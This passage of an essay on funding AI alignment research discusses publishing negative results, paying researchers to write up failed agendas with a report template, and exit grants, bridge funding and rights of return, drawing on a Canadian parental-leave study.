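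Both types have a high bar for originality and significance. One of the example papers for negative results proves that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The other overturned a common explanation of why neural networks work on new data. Papers like these contradict something many people believed, but few people hold any belief about an unconventional agenda. Still, the conference's handbook may help, because NeurIPS (2026) instructs reviewers to reward authors for being open about the limits of their work.

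Workshops have lower requirements for negative results. I Can't Believe It's Not Better held one at the ICLR conference in 2026 for negative results on language models, including failed attempts to align them. Its 2025 workshop also accepted "tiny papers" of at most two pages, which had to describe a problem, an attempt to solve it with deep learning and the negative outcome. An earlier call for papers expressed a preference for explaining the failure but did not require an explanation if the result would still interest others. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP may suit theorists better, because it accepts proofs or arguments that a method should not be expected to work. It also accepts early results from approaches outside the mainstream.

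These venues mostly serve people reporting their own failures. Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to add a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge published work, probably starting with a pilot. Reviewers would judge whether each submission was correct, substantive, constructive and significant, and the original authors would have a chance to respond. The conference would link accepted critiques to the papers they challenge so readers could find both. Visibility is currently a problem. One critique in the online journal Distill has received 2% as many citations as the famous paper it challenged.

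Critics of the proposal could point out that the main program already accepts important refutations, or worry that a special track would attract petty attacks. Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one whose authors later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

NeurIPS has adopted a track narrower than the proposed one, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. The challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for its first year as an official track, while the whole conference received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. Neither track would help a researcher much if nobody else has published on their idea. That researcher's best options are a workshop, a forum post or a report on the funder's website.

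### Prizes and a paid final month

Prizes cost little to offer. The *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* workshop at ICLR 2026 announced spotlight talks and two awards for outstanding submissions. An award gives an author something to list on a CV, but it mostly attracts people who can afford to write without pay. If 18 researchers with failed agendas compete for one $10,000 prize, each would win about $560 on average, far less than the $5,000 that a month of writing costs.

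A funder can offer an extra month's pay to every researcher who stops an agenda, so that they can write a public report on it. Suppose the funder makes 20 two-year grants of $120,000 and 18 of the agendas fail. The extra months would cost $90,000, less than 4% of the $2.4 million in grants. The grant agreement could say: "If you stop this agenda, we will pay you for one more month to write a public report. We will pay whatever the report concludes." The researcher should be able to take the month as soon as the agenda ends, before details fade and collaborators leave.

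The funder can hold back part of the payment until the report appears, but should not require a conference to accept it. A prize is a good addition. The funder could award it two years later, after asking other researchers which reports had saved them time.

### Too many reports and too few readers

Paying people to publish failures could give readers many trivial ones when they already have too much to read. arXiv, the main site where computer scientists and mathematicians post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported that these submissions had led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On October 1, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it decides how to handle papers written with AI.

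Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count toward arXiv's author cap, and that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns to submit. The cap did not reduce total submissions at first, and arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

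Few people with a failed agenda write more than two papers a month, so the cap will rarely stop them. But someone who works alone has nobody to take turns submitting with, and anyone near the limit will probably submit their successes first. Getting anyone to read the report is a bigger problem.

Reports of negative results can go into a searchable public collection, with one page for each agenda and a link to the details. A funder can keep trivial failures out by asking whether a sensible person might have tried the idea and whether the report would change what that person does. A bug that took a week to find fails this test. Several funders could share one collection, so that researchers don't have to search a dozen websites before starting work.

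### When the failure is the researcher's fault

A report can also do harm by discouraging people from a good idea. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being right, and each group that tries it has a 50% chance of missing a real effect because the work is hard to do well. After one failure, the idea still has about a 5% chance of being right. If the report discourages all five other groups that would have tried the idea, it saves 30 months of work, or $150,000 at $5,000 a month. But those groups would have had about a 5% chance of finding that the idea works, so stopping them would be a mistake if the idea is worth more than about $3 million, which is not much for a breakthrough in alignment.

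A failure in a stronger test, such as the one with 20 small networks, would leave the idea with less than a 1% chance. The strength of the test therefore matters as much as the result, and the author should state the test's strength at the top of the report. If a potentially important idea fails a weak test, paying one more group to try a different method is better than everyone giving up.

Authors can also separate what they observed from what they believe. Smith and colleagues reported that linear probes had beaten their autoencoders on one task. Their broader view, that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, drew on several groups' work. Marks could accept the result while disputing that view.

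### When AI can rerun the experiment

AI changes this calculation by making experiments faster. If AI agents cut the work in the first example from six months to a week, a report that half of the other groups read would save only two and a half weeks, which would no longer justify a month of writing. The report would still be worthwhile if AI also helped the author finish it in a day. Reports on quick experiments should therefore be short, and working code will often be more useful than a long discussion.

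When experiments are easy to run, readers can also check more easily for poor execution. A skeptical reader can ask an AI agent to rerun the code, fix a suspected bug and try a larger model. The author's reputation then matters less, which helps unknown researchers most.

But when experiments are easy to run, it is more important to report how many attempts failed. In the test with 20 small networks, someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing. If agents try 100 useless variations, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will pass by luck. A researcher who publishes only the variations that passed misleads readers. One report should cover the whole search and give the number of variations tried, instead of presenting each failure as a separate result.

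Reports on slow or conceptual work should keep more of their value, because researchers can't settle whether a definition captures the right problem by rerunning an experiment. These reports can still become outdated as AI models improve, so every report needs a date and the names of any models the researcher used.

### A template for the report

This template continues the example of a researcher who hoped to detect new goals from a network's weights. All of the results are invented.

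| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A quantity calculated from a network's weights rises before the network starts to pursue a new goal. |
| Why it seemed plausible | It rose in the two networks I studied before the grant. |
| Test | Three versions on 20 small networks. I set the pass mark of 15 correct answers before starting. |
| Result | 11, 9 and 12 correct. |
| Could the test have succeeded? | Yes. The best version got 19 of 20 right when I made the new goal obvious. A method that is right 85% of the time would pass 93% of the time. |
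| Likely explanation | 70%: the quantity does not track goals. 20%: the networks were too small. 10%: I made a mistake. |
| What others can skip | These three versions, in networks of this size. |
| What remains open | Larger networks and other ways to locate goals. |
| When to try again | If someone finds where a network stores its goals. |
| Cost and materials | Eleven months and $4,000 of computing. Code, data, dated plan and list of AI models used. |

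The probabilities in the explanation are rough, but assigning them makes the author consider each possibility. Soares listed three possible causes of MIRI's failure without saying how likely each was, so readers could not tell whether the theory deserved another attempt. A theorist can state an obstacle or give a counterexample in place of the test.

### What to do on receiving one

A funder that asks for honest reports and then ignores them will soon get bland ones. It should:

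1. Reply within two weeks, with at least one question that shows someone read the report.
2. Ask a second person, or an AI agent that the person supervises, to rerun the easy case and look for mistakes. The author should have a chance to correct any before publication.
3. Publish the report in the shared collection and send it directly to people working on similar ideas.
4. Check whether other grants depend on the assumption that failed. If five more grantees are relying on it, the report may be worth more to the funder than a modest success.
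5. Count it at renewal as a completed piece of work, and offer the author a reference that describes how they ran the test.

An employer can use the report in an interview. A candidate who did the work should be able to explain why the idea seemed promising, which result was most damaging and what they would now do differently. The employer could also give the candidate a new proposal with a hidden flaw and ask them to design the smallest test that would expose it. Someone who has just spent a year on a failed agenda may be unusually good at this, and the employer will learn more from the answer than from the number of papers on the candidate's CV.

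## Ending support without ending a career

An honest report on a failed agenda can help a researcher get the next job, but it provides no income during the search. A funder that decides not to renew a grant still has to choose how to end the funding, and most of the good options work only if someone agreed to them long before that decision.

### Five ways to stop

| How support ends | Who pays | When to promise it | What it protects |
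|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt end | The researcher, from savings | No promise | The funder's budget |
| Exit grant | The departing funder | In the original agreement | Income during a job search |
| Taper | The departing funder, in shrinking amounts | In the original agreement | Part of that income, for longer |
| Bridge | Another funder or a university | Before the old grant runs out | Someone who already has money or a job in sight |
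| Job to return to | The old employer, which keeps a post open | Before the researcher leaves | Salary, seniority and references |

Ending support abruptly is sometimes reasonable. The MacArthur Foundation had four approaches to ending support, depending on what kind of money a grantee had received and for how long. One, according to *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, was simply to stop paying grantees who did not face "catastrophic disruption," probably those with early-stage work or money for a specific proposal. That rule suits organizations with several sources of income. But an early-stage grant to an independent researcher is often their whole salary, so an alignment funder should ask how much of the grantee's income would disappear.

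Ending a grant abruptly also hurts people other than the grantee. When Vashti Sawtelle, a professor at Michigan State University, lost a National Science Foundation grant, eleven people lost paid positions, according to AIP, a federation of physical science societies. Sawtelle applied to a private foundation for bridge funding to support a graduate student, who would otherwise probably have to work two jobs and finish her dissertation late.

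A taper spreads the same money over more time. With $30,000, a funder could pay someone $5,000 a month for six months, or $5,000 a month for three months and then $2,500 a month for another six. The researcher should be able to choose between these, because the taper suits a person who can find part-time work, but someone with $4,500 a month in rent and childcare would run short in the fourth month. Howard Hughes investigators get two years of reduced support after a failed review, but they also have university posts.

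Bridge funding is cheap when the recipient has something lined up next. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $12,000 for two months of living expenses while someone waited to join an American think tank. Another person got $11,560 for two months, partly as bridge funding, to finish a report on AI governance.

Universities can also provide bridge funding. After the mass termination of federal grants at Harvard, senior faculty in arts and sciences could get 80% of their operating expenses for the 2025 fiscal year, with some exclusions. Harvard FAS's *FAS Research Continuity Funding FAQs* (2025) required them first to spend the research money they controlled down to a 25% reserve. Independent researchers have no such account. If a funder copied the condition by making them use up their personal savings first, they would lose the money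 they need to live on during a proper job search.

University bridge funding often fails anyway. Tham and colleagues concluded from their NIH data that laboratories with one major grant could not use other sources to cover even fairly short funding gaps. A researcher who starts looking for bridge funding after the money stops will probably be too late.

### What an exit scheme costs

The funder in the earlier example spends $2.4 million on 20 two-year grants of $60,000 a year, and 18 of the projects fail. Giving each of those 18 researchers six months' pay, or $30,000, when their grant ends would add $540,000, or 22.5%, to the funder's spending. Including the extra month's pay for writing up each failure, the total added would be $630,000, or about 26%. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative.

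A fund that cannot raise more money has to make fewer grants. With $2.4 million, it could make 16 grants at $150,000 each, including $30,000 set aside for every grantee.

| | 20 grants without exit pay | 16 grants with exit pay |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes, at 10% each | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance of at least one success | 88% | 81% |
| Success rate needed to expect two successes | 10% | 12.5% |

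The funder therefore breaks even on successes if exit pay raises the success rate by a quarter. Part of that increase could come from extra research time, because a researcher who would otherwise spend the last three months of the grant looking for work gets 24 months of research instead of 21, or 14% more. The rest would have to come from better applicants or bolder ideas, and a funder can only guess how much those would add.

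The scheme may also keep people in the field. If exit pay cuts the share of the 18 who leave from 50% to 10%, about seven more people stay, at a cost of $75,000 each, which is less than a two-year grant to a newcomer. If it cuts the share only to 40%, fewer than two more people stay, at $300,000 each. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to the truth in alignment.

Monthly payments that stop when the researcher starts a job would cost less. If the average search took four months, the total would fall to $360,000, or 15%. Stopping payments gives people a reason to delay starting work, so the funder could let them keep half of the remaining payments. The total would then be $450,000, or about 19%.

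Six months' exit pay is too much for a very small grant. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, an average of roughly $42,000. Adding $30,000 in exit pay would raise the cost of an average grant by about 70%. A fairer rule would be one month of exit pay for every four months of funding, so a two-year grant would end with six months' pay and a six-month grant with six weeks' pay.

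### What alignment funders have done

Open Philanthropy has paid exit grants to organizations. Its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant (October 2023)* records $1,866,559 to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, for about a year of operations. That was a little under half of the center's previous grant, $4,025,729 six months earlier, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*. The Foundation for American Innovation, which was working on AI safety policy, received $423,500, according to Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*.

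In a 2023 comment on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, someone from FAR, an alignment research organization, praised Open Philanthropy for giving exit grants when it stopped funding an organization. The commenter still thought it unhealthy that most people's funding came from one source.

An independent researcher cannot tell from any of this what to expect. Open Philanthropy's career-transition grants were one-off by default. The Long-Term Future Fund's two bridge payments are closer to what an individual needs, but each was a separate grant that the fund could have refused.

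A funder that leaves a whole area should pay people for longer. One commenter on such a departure compared it with American layoff rules, which require more notice when many people will be looking for work at once. The commenter also pointed out that the funder's earlier grants had often helped put people in that position. If a major funder gave up on agent foundations, a dozen theorists might apply for the same few posts, and six months of pay might not be enough.

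### Why the promise belongs in the agreement

One participant in the early-career grants discussion told applicants to largely discount Open Philanthropy's informal assurances, including promises of exit grants, and thought the same advice held for many funders, perhaps most. This person considered Open Philanthropy no less trustworthy than other funders but thought applicants tended to believe its forecasts more. Published grants show that the foundation has paid some exit grants, but a grant to an organization does not help an individual who is relying on something encouraging a grantmaker said on a call.

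Funders can break such promises without meaning to. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a program called EA Grants, which usually made grants of under $60,000. Ross took over the program in December 2018 and interviewed former employees and grantees while reconstructing its records. In *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program*, Ross (2019) admitted that staff had sometimes promised grants verbally without fully documenting them. At least one person waited about a year for the money, and Ross knew of cases in which delays had contributed to financial or career difficulties.

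A fund can also run short of money. In early July 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund had about $993,000 in reserve after spending about $1 million a month that spring. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its funding bar. A manager who sincerely promised someone exit money in March could have been unable to pay it in July. Another commenter in the 2023 discussion recalled that after FTX collapsed, some promised grants never arrived, and that some organizations were reluctant to spend money they had already received in case they had to return it.

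Even a written award can be canceled, and reinstating it may not restore the lost time. Annelise Mennicke, a professor of social work, got a canceled NIH grant back, but the notice did not extend it to make up for the three and a half months it had been void. The employee who had administered it no longer worked at the agency, according to CASW's *Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal* (2025).

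So the exit payment belongs in the signed agreement, backed by money that the funder has already set aside. A fuller version of the phase-down clause might read:

"If we do not renew this grant for any reason, including our own closure, we will pay you $5,000 a month for six months. You do not have to work for this money. If we interrupt your payments during the grant, we will add the missing months to the end. The only exceptions are fraud, serious misconduct and stopping work during the grant."

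### The Canadian leave reform

An exit grant gives researchers time to look for a job, but those with a right to return to their old job don't need to look. The closest evidence on whether such a right changes what people are willing to try comes from new mothers in Canada.

*Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?* (Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu, 2016) studies a reform that extended job-protected leave to at least a year for mothers who gave birth on or after December 31, 2000. Provinces had previously guaranteed about 30 weeks on average. The cutoff had no exceptions, so a woman who gave birth one day before it got the old leave.

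A cutoff like this allows a regression discontinuity design. Women who gave birth just before and just after it should be alike on average, apart from the leave they could take. The method fits one line to the outcomes before the cutoff and another to those after it, then measures the gap where the two lines meet the cutoff:

*y* = *α* + *τA* + *βd* + *γAd* + error

Here *y* is 1 if the mother was later an entrepreneur and 0 if not, *d* is the number of days from the cutoff to the birth, and *A* is 1 for births on or after the cutoff and 0 for earlier ones. The *β* and *γ* terms allow each line its own slope, and *τ* is the jump between the lines at the cutoff.

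A jump at the end of the year could have other causes, such as a change in tax rules. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore also estimated the jump for fathers, who rarely took the leave, and subtracted it from the jump for mothers. Their main sample represented 86,565 parents whose first child arrived within 60 days of the cutoff.

About five years later, the longer leave had raised the share of mothers who earned at least half their income from self-employment by 1.9 percentage points. In the sample, 4.2% of mothers did so, so this is an increase of about 45%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 80%.

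Women could hardly have planned their pregnancies around the new leave, because no province announced it before November 2000, and the number of births did not jump significantly at the cutoff. Gottlieb and colleagues found no similar effect around December 31 in other years, and the effect was larger in provinces that extended leave more.

The reform also extended benefit payments, at 55% of earnings up to 413 Canadian dollars a week, so the money might explain the result. Quebec offers a partial test because it already guaranteed 70 weeks of protected leave, and only the benefit period changed there. The study found no significant effect in Quebec, so longer benefits alone do not seem to have been enough, although the smaller sample from a single province could miss a modest effect. Gottlieb and colleagues could not tell whether job protection would have worked without any income.

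Money may matter more to people who have no job to protect. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a French reform that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. After the reform, unemployed people started 8,966 firms a month, up from 5,660. Exit pay might likewise matter most to alignment researchers without a job, while a right to return might matter most to those who have one.

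### How far this applies to researchers

The new Canadian businesses were mostly in industries with low start-up costs or high failure rates. The effect was also concentrated among women from industries where people returning from self-employment took the largest pay cuts. A mathematician with a steady job and an unconventional framing is in a similar position, because the framing takes few resources to try, will probably fail, and could make it hard to return to a steady job.

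But the study measured whether people started businesses, and a fund also needs to know whether the research is good. The mothers had a new baby and about five extra months of leave, while an alignment agenda may take years. The extra leave also didn't change most mothers' plans, since an effect of 1.9 percentage points means roughly two more entrepreneurs for every 100 mothers.

People may also be afraid to use a right they have. Canadian fathers could have taken much of the new leave but took little of it. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research that attributes such reluctance to fear of how employers and co-workers would react. A researcher whose head of department resents the absence may hesitate for the same reason.

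### What a right of return could look like

A university could give a researcher two years of unpaid leave, specify the post they will return to and hire a fixed-term replacement. If the researcher doesn't have tenure, the university would also need to stop the tenure clock. The funder could pay for the search for a replacement, which would probably cost much less than six months of exit pay.

An AI laboratory changes its teams too often to hold a particular job open, but it could promise a returning researcher the same grade and pay. The laboratory and the researcher should agree beforehand on who owns the research and what the researcher may publish. Publication also matters when someone leaves a secretive institution for good. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a departing researcher hoped to work more openly but thought this might depend on the next employer. Anyone who leaves with years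 of private notes needs permission to show some of them.

A nonprofit with six employees can't hold a job open for two years. It could offer a returning employee a similar job if it has one, or six months' salary if it doesn't, with the funder guaranteeing that payment. The agreement might say: "You may return by January 15, 2029, to your present job or one with the same grade and pay. Please give us three months' notice. If we have no such job, you will receive six months' salary."

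Swedish employers must allow employees up to six months of leave to start a business, according to Gottlieb and colleagues. Six months would be long enough for the kind of paid trial described earlier, but not for a full research agenda.

New graduates have no job to return to, but some can arrange one in advance. The four founders of Warby Parker, an eyewear company, all accepted jobs starting after business school in case the company did not look promising by then. A graduate with an unusual research idea could ask an employer or a doctoral program to hold a place for a year.

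### Paying for work afterwards

Some funders pay for work after seeing how it turned out. In June 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund made a retroactive grant of $27,000 for managing the first two rounds of MATS. Finished work is easier to judge than a proposal, and funders avoid paying people who do no work.

A prize paid years later does little for a researcher who must pay rent now. Suppose a funder offers $200,000, five years from now, for any agenda that proves valuable, and a researcher has a 10% chance of winning it. The offer is worth $20,000 on average, or four months' pay, and will most likely pay nothing. The researcher could try to sell the claim to an investor, but a two-year agenda costs $120,000, so the prize would have to be at least $1.2 million for the investor just to break even on average.

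Retroactive funding raises the reward for success, which is a more expensive way to persuade cautious people than improving the worst outcome. It makes more sense as an addition to exit pay. For example, a funder could pay someone whose abandoned agenda turned out, years later, to contain a lemma that another team needed.

### Uncommitted applicants and a crowded field

A funder might worry that exit pay will attract people who don't care much about the work. An applicant who could earn $100,000 a year elsewhere would give up $100,000 by accepting a two-year grant of $60,000 a year, even with six months of exit pay. The grant and exit pay come to $150,000, while the other job would pay $250,000 over the same two and a half years.

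The other applicant could earn only $40,000 a year and would come out $50,000 ahead. But $40,000 of that gain comes from the grant itself and only $10,000 from the exit pay, so abolishing exit pay would leave most of the temptation in place. The funder's main protection is therefore careful selection, followed by reading the work record.

The Canadian results are mildly reassuring. Longer leave increased the number of mothers who ran incorporated businesses or employed people, and had no significant effect on the number who ran unincorporated businesses or worked without employees. In most cases, though, the difference between the effects on stronger and weaker businesses was not statistically significant, and some weak businesses may have closed before the census five years later.

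A harder objection to answer is that exit money keeps people in a field that does not need them. The managers who closed the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders were looking for ways to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees. That suggests good projects are scarcer than money, but it does not mean the field needs everyone whose agenda has failed. AI models may also take over some of the work these people do best.

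The funder can avoid much of this problem by not requiring the researcher to stay in alignment. The researcher should be as free to use the money to retrain as a nurse as to write another proposal. When the funder announces its decision, it should also say honestly whether it expects to support the researcher again. "We would like to see your next idea" and "We do not expect to fund you again" lead to very different job searches, and a researcher who hears the second in month 22 still has eight months of pay left to act on it.
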